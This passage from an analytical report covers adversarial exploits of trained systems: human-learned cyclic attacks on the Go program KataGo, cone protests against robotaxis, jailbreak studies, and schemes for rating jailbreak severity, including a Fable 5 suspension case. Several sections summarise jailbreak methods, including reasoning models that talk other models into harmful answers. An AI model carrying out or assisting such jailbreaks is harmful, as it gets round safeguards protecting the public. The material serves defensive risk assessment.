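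Wang and colleagues give a rule that covers both gaps. The player follows the trained adversary's steps, starting with a small group as bait for KataGo to surround, but must also hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. The online explainer also advises players to carry on even when a count of liberties suggests that the race to capture is hopeless, which a good player would find hard to do unprompted.

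A rule can also lose a necessary detail as it spreads. Vice reported that the winning player made a large loop of stones around one of the program's groups while distracting it elsewhere. This description leaves out the bait, and a player who simply surrounded an ordinary group of KataGo's stones would be attacking a group that KataGo can defend.

### Fourteen wins in fifteen games

The winning player was Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers. He learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records, then played without help from a computer. His opponent was JBXKata005, a customized version of KataGo run by someone outside the research team. It was then the strongest bot that people could play on KGS, a public Go server. The press reported that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, or 93%, which the research paper gives as a win rate of over 90%.

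According to *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, Pelrine captured the ring even in the one game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He therefore triggered the flaw in all 15 games and won 14. Because the sample is small, a 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from 68% to nearly 100%.

Pelrine then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won each time. With nine stones, a top professional would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. The nine-stone game is also good evidence that the attack works even when executed sloppily. When Pelrine had surrounded the ring, his encirclement had many weak points, and the bot could easily have saved itself by capturing key stones or making its group safe inside, but it did neither.

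### Why people carried the attack further than the program did

The trained adversary had won 97% of its games against KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tested it against two programs it had never played, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, both searching deeply enough to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

Even a 3.5% win rate is far higher than a player of the adversary's general strength should achieve. A member of the research team commented on the online explainer that a player who beat the world's top-ranked player this often would rank in about the top 250. The adversary ranks among beginners, so it must have won by using a flaw that the other programs share. Its games confirm this, since its wins came from capturing rings.

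People did much better than the adversary against some of these programs. Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move. He also beat Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits, but the published examples are single wins, so they don't give a success rate. Others have since used the attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is proprietary, so an attacker can evidently learn a trick on a program that anyone can download and then use it on one that outsiders can't inspect.

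The adversary did badly partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting its opponents' moves. Its training also gave it habits that suit only KataGo. The adversary is losing for most of a game and depends on the victim continuing to play elsewhere. A program that evaluates itself as far ahead has dozens of moves that all appear to win, and two programs with the same blind spot may choose different ones. One of those moves may save the ring by chance, even if the program never detected the danger. The adversary learned to prevent the accidental rescues that KataGo tends to make, but its training gave it no incentive to guard against moves that KataGo never plays.

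Pelrine's play relied less on the habits of one program. In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he arranged the stones so that closing the ring was objectively KataGo's best move, which any strong program would tend to play. He understood what he needed from the position, so he could find another way to get it when the opponent did something unexpected.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the adversary, because Pelrine could adjust from one game to the next, whereas the adversary had stopped learning and had never been trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. Wu expects that an adversary trained against those programs would beat them consistently. In a later test, the original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the vision-transformer program at 512 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, even though cyclic attacks also work on that program. So if a developer replays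 someone else's trained attack and it fails, that is only weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

### How weak can the player be?

Pelrine is a poor test of how much skill the attack needs, because he was a strong amateur, ranked about 6 dan. Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. According to the online explainer, his level is comparable to an international master's in chess, and its readers probably couldn't do what he did. But Vice reported that even intermediate players could exploit the weakness.

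Some evidence supports Vice's version. When news of Pelrine's wins broke, a participant in RobertJasiek's thread pointed out that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, had reported a successful attack two months earlier. This appears to be a win posted in the Online Go Server discussion, against a KataGo bot limited to 50 playouts (roughly the same as visits) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that their strongest KataGo network would rank in the world's top 750 with 8 playouts and is superhuman beyond 128. If the bot used a comparable network, the amateur beat an opponent of professional strength. But this is a single game, and nobody recorded how many attempts came before it.

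Beating KataGo takes even less skill when it doesn't search. A member of the research team who ranks below 20 kyu tried to copy the passing attack by hand. He failed against KataGo as configured in the experiments, but won by 18.5 points under computer rules against a bot ranked 8 dan on KGS, which ran without search and with a setting that makes KataGo more likely to pass. Wang and colleagues also wrote a program that plays random legal moves around the edge of the board. It won 45% of its games as White against the strongest KataGo network without search, and all of its games against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It rarely beat the strongest network when that network used four visits per move.

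So the more search KataGo does, the more skill a person needs to beat it this way. The person has to lead KataGo into building the ring while it still evaluates its position as winning. This skill is separate from general strength at Go, which the trained adversary also lacks, but at high search settings it seems to take an expert or a great deal of practice.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

Some exploits need no skill from the start. In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, published videos of its members placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis operated by Waymo and Cruise. The taxis stopped and did not move until someone intervened. The activists were protesting against a plan to let both companies expand, and encouraged others to join in.

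In this case, all six steps happened as one. Anyone could reproduce the failure on the next empty taxi, the rule fit in a sentence, and it worked on cars from two companies with different software. A short video was enough to pass it on. Nobody had to train an adversary or have any access to the policy beyond standing next to the car.

The cars may not have had a flaw in the sense that KataGo does. Stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained object on the bonnet, which might be hiding a pedestrian from the sensors or be a sign of a collision. A car that drove off regardless would be harder to obstruct but more dangerous. The activists exploited the cars' caution, which a developer can't remove as freely as a Go programmer can correct a program's misjudgment of a ring of stones.

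Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would report interference with its cars to the police. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator still voted three to one to let both companies charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost its permits that October after another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her along the road. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo has continued to expand.

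Each cone also stopped only one car, and somebody had to place it in public, often in view of the car's cameras. By contrast, thousands of people can paste the same piece of text to defeat a language model's safeguards, all at once and from anywhere.

### Jailbreaks that people copy, buy or delegate

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how such text spreads by collecting 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested the prompts on six language models, using questions from 13 forbidden categories. The five most effective prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Only 28 accounts had kept refining their prompts over more than 100 days, so a few persistent people did the skilled work and everyone else could copy it.

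Writing a jailbreak didn't always take much skill either. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to write their own, and participants often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Developers can also find and block prompts on public forums more easily than any other kind, so the 95% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for current systems.

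Other people pay someone to handle the model for them. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) examined 212 services from underground markets that offer language models for purposes such as writing malware and phishing emails. They traced the services to eight underlying models and recovered 182 prompts that sellers had used to get around the safeguards of public models. Some sellers didn't need a jailbreak because they ran freely available models with few safeguards. Either way, the buyer sees an ordinary chat window and may never learn which flaw, if any, the service depends on.

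The newest option is to have a model carry out the attack. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) a general instruction to talk another model into answering a harmful request. The four models then planned and held the conversations without further help. The study used nine target models and 70 harmful requests, and other language models scored how harmful the answers were.

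The study's 97% success rate, which corresponds to 68 of the 70 requests, pools every pairing of attacker and target, so it isn't the chance that a given attack on a given model works. Results varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximally harmful answer to 90% of the requests at some point, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only about 3%. Qwen3, one of the four attackers, rarely got such an answer from any target. In 2025, a user with a good attacker and a weak target would have needed almost no skill, but the same method nearly always failed against the most resistant target.

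When a developer blocks a copied prompt, somebody has to notice and write a new version. If the user delegates the attack to a model, the model does that work during the conversation by reading each refusal and trying something else, so the user doesn't need a rule that still works when varied. The main obstacle becomes finding a capable model that will carry out the attack, which gives the developers of attacking models some control over the exploit too.

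### Getting an answer and being able to use it

Knowing how to handle a model is different from having the subject expertise to cause harm with its answer. The Go player who captured an enormous group and still lost knew how to handle the model but didn't know enough about Go to win.

One can think of the chance that an attempt leads to harm as a product:

P(harm) = P(the model answers) × P(the answer is correct and complete) × P(the user can carry it out)

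Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose a novice with a copied jailbreak gets an answer 95% of the time, a quarter of those answers are good enough to act on, and the novice could carry out one in ten of the good ones. Multiplying these gives about a 2.4% chance of success. A perfect jailbreak would raise it only to 2.5%, whereas a model that also coached the novice well enough to double the last factor would raise it to almost 5%. These numbers are invented, although a quarter is the upper limit Chu and colleagues found for the share of complete answers when they rescored successful jailbreaks.

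The jailbreak may also make the answer worse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the jailbreaks best at getting past a model's refusals tended to make its answers less capable. An expert would notice the mistakes and could ask again, but a novice, who most needs the help, often can't tell a working answer from a plausible wrong one.

The last factor matters more for some harms than for others. For a scam email or a harassing message, the user only has to send the text. A dangerous physical process also requires materials, equipment and practical experience, which a chatbot's answer doesn't supply. An agent that has been persuaded to do a harmful task can carry it out with its own tools, so the user contributes neither kind of skill.

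### Flaws that stay hard to use

Some flaws are hard to turn from a record into a rule that people can follow. After KataGo's developer began training it on cyclic positions, Tseng and colleagues trained three new adversaries against it, and Pelrine tried to learn each attack by hand. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes his attempts.

| Attack | Trained adversary | Pelrine |
|---|---|---|
| "Gift" attack | Won 91% at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit; several human attempts at 256 and 512 failed |
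| "Continuous" cyclic attack | Won 65% at 4,096 visits | Won at 512 visits, after more than 20 failed attempts |
| "Big" cyclic attack | Won 56% at 65,536 visits, against a newer network | Won at 4,096 visits, after two failed attempts |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from capturing one in return. This can bring a dead group of the adversary's back to life. Pelrine could set up all the visible parts of the trap, but when KataGo searched more deeply, it didn't offer the gift. The researchers suspect that the attack also depends on how highly KataGo rates moves elsewhere on the board. If another move rates much higher, KataGo plays that instead, and if it searches the trap too deeply, it detects the danger. The adversary learned this balance from a huge number of games, but a person can't see it on the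 board and so can't turn it into a rule to follow.

People were able to understand one part of the continuous attack. In many failed attempts, Pelrine built and surrounded the ring correctly, but KataGo defended it in time. He finally won by disguising his last threat as a large, natural capture that also removed one of the ring's liberties. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring.

The big cyclic attack was much easier for Pelrine, even though KataGo was searching eight times as many positions. Its rings are larger, a feature a person can see and aim for. He may also have benefited from practice, since he won with it in July 2024, after winning with the gift attack in March and the continuous attack in May.

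Other flaws are hard to use because the situation that triggers them is hard to create. To make the humanoid runner fall over, for example, a person would have to hold a contorted pose that a program found through millions of steps of trial and error. A flaw that depends on a starting position correct to several decimal places is even harder for a person to exploit, although the policy may still run into it by accident.

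## Which flaws should a developer repair first?

Developers often know of more flaws than they can repair at once, so they need a way to decide which to repair first. 0DIN's bounty programme, which pays people to find weaknesses in AI models, receives hundreds of reports a month, according to Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*. A flaw that anyone can use isn't necessarily the most urgent, because it may not let them do much harm.

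### Expected harm

One way to rank flaws is by how much harm each would probably cause if nobody repaired it:

expected harm = number of people able to use the flaw × chance that each of them does × added harm per use

The table applies this to a hypothetical pair of flaws, and then to a more harmful version of the first.

| | People able to use it | Chance that each does | Added harm per use | Expected harm |
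|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to use | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Easy to use | 100,000 | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Hard to use, more harmful | 10 | 1% | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The easy flaw is ten times as urgent as the first hard flaw, but only a tenth as urgent as the more harmful version of the hard flaw. The hard flaw becomes more urgent than the easy one when its harm exceeds 10,000 units per use.

These flaws behave differently in ways an average may not show. The easy flaw would lead to about 1,000 small harms, and the developer would soon hear about them. Only ten people could use the hard flaw, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, which leaves about a 90% chance that nobody ever will. A year without incidents is therefore almost no evidence that the developer was right not to repair the hard flaw.

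"Added" harm excludes anything the attacker could have done without the flaw, so it depends on who the attacker is. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that the same model can create very different levels of risk in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state programme, because each already has some of the skills and materials they need. A careful developer would estimate the expected harm from each group separately and add the results.

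Technical sophistication may not be a good guide to how much risk an attacker poses, according to Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Nobody knows any of these quantities precisely. If each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 27, which is enough to reverse the order of the first two flaws in the table. A developer can use estimates like these to rank flaws that differ by orders of magnitude, but not flaws that differ by a factor of two.

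Developers also tend to measure only some of the formula's inputs. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. Testing whether a model can carry out a hacking task identifies a hazard and partly informs the estimate of frequency, but doesn't measure consequences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) argues for estimating the rest too, so that regulators can eventually set limits on expected harm. It notes that nuclear power and aviation made a similar move from qualitative to quantitative assessment.

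Some flaws cause harm without an attacker. For a self-driving car, the first two factors become the number of trips and the chance that the flaw causes a crash on each trip. If a fleet makes 20 million trips a year, a flaw that causes a crash once in a million trips would cause about 20 crashes a year.

The order of repairs should also depend on how long each takes. Suppose flaw A causes 1,000 units of expected harm per day and takes 20 days to repair, while flaw B causes 100 and takes one day. If the developer starts with A, the total harm before both are repaired is 22,100 units. Starting with B reduces this to 21,100. A single team can minimize total harm by dividing each flaw's daily harm by its repair time and repairing the flaws in order from the highest result to the lowest. Here the results are 100 for B and 50 for A, so B comes first. The developer might also restrict access to the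 system while it works on A.

### What software security learned

Software companies have faced this problem for decades, and three of their systems are especially relevant here. The first is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the base metrics describe the qualities of a vulnerability that don't change over time or across users' environments. Other metrics cover current threats and the user's environment, but if nobody fills them in, the score reflects the worst case.

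Many organizations used the base score alone to decide what to repair. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found this no better than picking vulnerabilities at random. A base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) addresses the first of these gaps. It uses more than 1,400 pieces of information about each vulnerability to estimate the probability that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organizations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs. But EPSS doesn't estimate how much harm an attack would do to a particular organization.

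Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. The user answers questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, whether the system is exposed to the internet and whether an attack can be automated, and the answers determine how soon to act. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC. The user still needs data to answer the questions, and Resilient Cyber notes that this data remains incomplete.

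Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs, ranks near the top in both of the first two systems. An attacker could run their own code on a machine just by getting a program there to log a certain kind of text. SLF4J's *Comments on the log4shell(CVE-2021-44228) vulnerability* gives its severity as 10 out of 10. Its EPSS score in February 2024 was 0.976, higher than for 99.998% of published vulnerabilities, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*. The two systems disagree about many other vulnerabilities.

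Several assumptions behind these systems don't hold for trained policies:

- **A stable severity.** The CVSS base score doesn't change when attackers get better tools. The harm that a jailbreak adds can fall to nothing when another company releases a model that does the same thing without one.
- **A record to learn from.** EPSS relies on a long history of attacks on catalogued software vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks have no comparable public record, and it is often unclear whether two differently worded prompts use the same flaw.
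- **A known target.** A software vulnerability usually lets an attacker into a particular system, so the harm depends on what that system contains. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware can use the malware against anyone.

The third assumption still holds for prompt injection, because the harm depends on what the hijacked agent can do. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a customer service chatbot and a model that can change a company's production systems. The same attack would be far worse against the second.

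### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June 2026 and published an early draft within days. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's most capable models for defensive security work. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores them on four axes.

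| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
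| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first axis concerns hacking expertise, and the third concerns skill with language models. Anthropic lowers the capability gain score if the model produces many outputs and only an expert could tell which ones work, because the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

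An assessor works out the level in three steps:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, or "informational".
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add all four scores together. The total gives an initial level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Levels 1 to 4 are called low, medium, high and critical.
3. Raise the level if the scores seem to understate the real risk. The assessor can never lower it.

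Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise a jailbreak's level. The jailbreak may have produced one extremely dangerous output, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if it rarely works. It may exploit something so fundamental that a repair will take a long time. Or it may become much worse when combined with another unrepaired flaw.

A more severe flaw can reasonably be repaired after a less severe one. A flaw that takes a year to repair will do more harm than one that takes a day, so it should have a higher severity level. But the long repair time is a reason to finish quick repairs first and protect users in some other way in the meantime.

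Anthropic intends the levels to be roughly exponential, with each several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores is therefore roughly equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, which is how expected harm is calculated. With powers of ten, the first hard flaw in the opening example scores 1 for ten people, −2 for a 1% chance and 3 for 1,000 units of harm. The total is 2, which represents 10², or 100 units of expected harm. The easy flaw scores 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, which represents 1,000 units. Adding works only if a point represents roughly the same multiple of harm on every axis.

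Because the scale adds scores together, it needs a special rule for jailbreaks that give attackers no new capability. Without the rule, such a jailbreak could still score points for being public and easy to use. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example from the draft's appendix in which a jailbroken model produces a harmless database attack found in common tutorials. That jailbreak gets CJS-0. A public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4.

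### A moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how much a jailbreak's level depends on what other tools can do. If a jailbreak had got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today the gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw, so the level drops to CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing.

This makes sense for a developer deciding what to repair today, but it also means that an old rating can become wrong even if the model hasn't changed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

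The baseline can change quickly. Claude Mythos is the class of Anthropic models whose hacking abilities led to Project Glasswing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in Anthropic's tests of attacks on the Chrome browser, a Mythos model produced 56 complete exploits in 410 attempts, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, produced 50. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in a Mythos-class model would therefore give attackers less new ability now than before GLM-5.3 came out.

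However, if the baseline includes other companies' models, developers may all leave a harmful flaw unrepaired. Suppose five models share a flaw that lets attackers jailbreak any of them to get the same dangerous help. Each developer can correctly say that attackers could get this help from the other four, and so score its own model's capability gain as zero. No developer then has a reason to repair the flaw first, even though the five flaws together may do a lot of harm. The score measures what one developer could achieve by acting alone, but a government that can make all five act needs to know what they could achieve together.

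Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Capability gain again limits the overall rating. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

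The newer framework defines some scores more concretely. A jailbreak gets the full 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets 3 for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. This second definition could cause trouble because the top of the scale is based on a comparison with the same model, while the bottom is based on a comparison with other tools. If a weak model lost all its safeguards but still couldn't do anything that other tools can't, the jailbreak would fit the descriptions of both the top and bottom scores.

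The Forum also says that a jailbreak that scores zero can still do harm, and that the developer should handle it through ordinary channels, such as its usage policies and standard security ratings.

### 0DIN's formula

0DIN had already been scoring jailbreaks before Anthropic published its scale. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

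BV is the share of tested vendors (the companies that make the models) whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models that are affected. RT, or retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the forbidden answers. All four range from 0 to 1.

Suppose that a jailbreak works on models from two of five vendors and on three of ten models. It works on every subject tested, and its answers score 80% on average:

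10 × (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 6.85

The result depends partly on which models the assessor tests. If the same three models were part of a set of 31, the most that 0DIN counts, BM would fall to about 0.1 and the score to about 6.55.

0DIN measures fidelity with standard tests that try to get forbidden content from a model, including instructions for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons, and the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book. A program then checks how much of that content each answer contains. This makes scores easy to reproduce, and outsiders can calculate them without inside knowledge of the models.

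But the formula ignores how capable the affected models are. In the example with five vendors and ten models, a jailbreak that works only on the most capable model, on every subject and with 80% fidelity, scores 6.05. One that works on all ten models with 70% fidelity scores 9.1, even if all ten are old models that add nothing to what an attacker can find online. Retargetability also gives each subject the same weight, so reproducing a novel counts as much as helping with a nerve agent.

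As a crude baseline, 0DIN rejects jailbreaks that work only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it considers these models too likely to break content rules anyway.

| Scheme | What it ranks by | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Severity and ease of attack | Whether anyone is attacking, and which systems are exposed |
| EPSS | Probability of an attack within 30 days | The harm an attack would do |
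| SSVC | How soon an organization should act | An order among flaws that get the same answer |
| CJS | What a jailbreak adds, and how easily it could spread | How many attackers want to use it, what the model can access, and harms other than cyberattacks |
| 0DIN's formula | Range of models and subjects, and quality of answers | What other tools can do, and how much skill the jailbreak takes |

None of these schemes was designed to rank accidental failures, such as those of a self-driving car. For KataGo, the cyclic attack deserved attention before the passing and gift attacks because it was the one people could use by hand against a superhuman opponent.

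### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, Anthropic and a government disagreed about how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but with stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking.

Amazon researchers found a way past these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code".

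Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, and that at least five other companies contacted them that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

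Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added almost nothing. Its first statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it named, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

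Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response didn't match the report's contents.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official said the administration didn't consider other companies' models a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report relayed in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It isn't clear what evidence officials had for this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with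 the company. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak would score zero or close to it for capability gain on the CJS scale. A score of exactly zero would make it CJS-0, however easy it was to use. Evidence that a Chinese group had used it wouldn't change the score, because the group could have got the same results from a model anyone can download. 0DIN's published tests cover drugs, weapons and copyright but not software vulnerabilities, so 0DIN would need a new test to score this jailbreak properly with its formula.

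But Anthropic's comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got from the model. Their results give a lower bound on what the jailbreak could do, just as a trained adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on how exploitable a Go program is. To find out whether the jailbreak also unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart, somebody would have to try it on problems weaker models can't solve. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its announcement gives results only for the vulnerabilities in the report.

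This uncertainty affects the ranking. Suppose a jailbreak that looks harmless has a 5% chance of letting ten capable people do the 100,000 units of added harm from the opening example. Its expected harm is then 5% of 10,000, or 500 units, even though it will probably turn out to add no harm. The developer should first test it on harder problems, which may take only days and would show whether the repair is urgent.

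The government seems to have judged the risk by what Mythos could do without safeguards, while Anthropic judged it by what the jailbreak had produced. The first approach makes almost any jailbreak of a very capable model an emergency. The second can miss a serious flaw if the people who found it tried only easy tasks.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The jailbreak would rank at or near the bottom of Anthropic's own severity scale, but Anthropic repaired it within three weeks because the government had made it urgent. Anthropic hopes a shared scale will prevent such cases by giving developers and governments an agreed way to discuss severity. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan also includes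 a shared playbook for responding.

The case isn't an independent test of the CJS scale. Anthropic wrote the scale after the suspension, and its most important axis matches the argument the company had used to defend itself, so a severe rating for this jailbreak would have been surprising.

### When developers grade themselves

The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects to companies owning the scale used to judge their own models, and compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring systems. The newsletter would prefer a body with broader membership to maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author discloses that he is a founding member of the OWASP scoring project.

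Assessors can only raise a level, which offers some protection because a developer can't calculate a high score and then lower it. But the developer also assigns the scores used in the calculation, and if it sets capability gain to zero, the other three axes don't count. Capability gain is also the hardest axis for outsiders to check, because they would need to know what the model can do without its safeguards.

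A developer may also misjudge its own systems. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the mistake itself, but during those months its rating rested on a false belief about its safeguards.

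Outsiders have incentives too. A researcher who earns a bounty for a serious jailbreak gains from a high score, and Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a developer of competing models. Letting an outsider decide the score therefore doesn't by itself make it accurate. Replacing judgments with measurements that others can repeat helps more.

The non-profit FAR.AI has shown how to do this for discoverability. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the group combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or hacking. The table shows how much it cost to find a universal jailbreak.

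| Model | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 (none found) |

A cost in dollars is much easier to compare between companies than a developer's own description of its safeguards. The figures for the last two models are lower bounds. They apply only to combinations of known techniques, so an attacker with a new idea might succeed for less.

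FAR.AI's test doesn't measure capability gain, which was the main point of dispute over Fable 5. Outsiders could measure it by running the jailbroken model, the same model without safeguards, and the best freely available alternatives on the same set of hard tasks, but few of them can run the version without safeguards. Anthropic has promised selected US government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. That might let them make this comparison, but the promise is voluntary and doesn't bind other developers.

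## Does retraining on known attacks remove a flaw?

The obvious way to repair a flaw is to train the policy on the attack that exposed it. KataGo's developer and outside researchers have tried this several times since 2022, along with some other repairs. Retraining reliably stopped the attacks it was aimed at, but each time a new search found another attack, usually a variant of the old one.

### A rule against passing

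Wang and colleagues made the first repair with a hard-coded rule rather than training. The passing attack wins because KataGo passes too early, so the rule let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory. A player keeps pass-alive territory even if they pass on every later turn. With the rule in place, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

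The rule made KataGo slightly weaker. KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits per move.

The rule doesn't change the network, which would still misjudge the positions that made it pass. But when Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the network with the rule in place, the adversary found the cyclic attack and never won through the passing trick, which the rule makes impossible. No equally simple rule is available for rings, because it would have to determine when a ring is in danger, which the network gets wrong.

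### More search

A developer could also let KataGo search more deeply instead of retraining the network, but the benefit grows slowly. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, and the true rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%.

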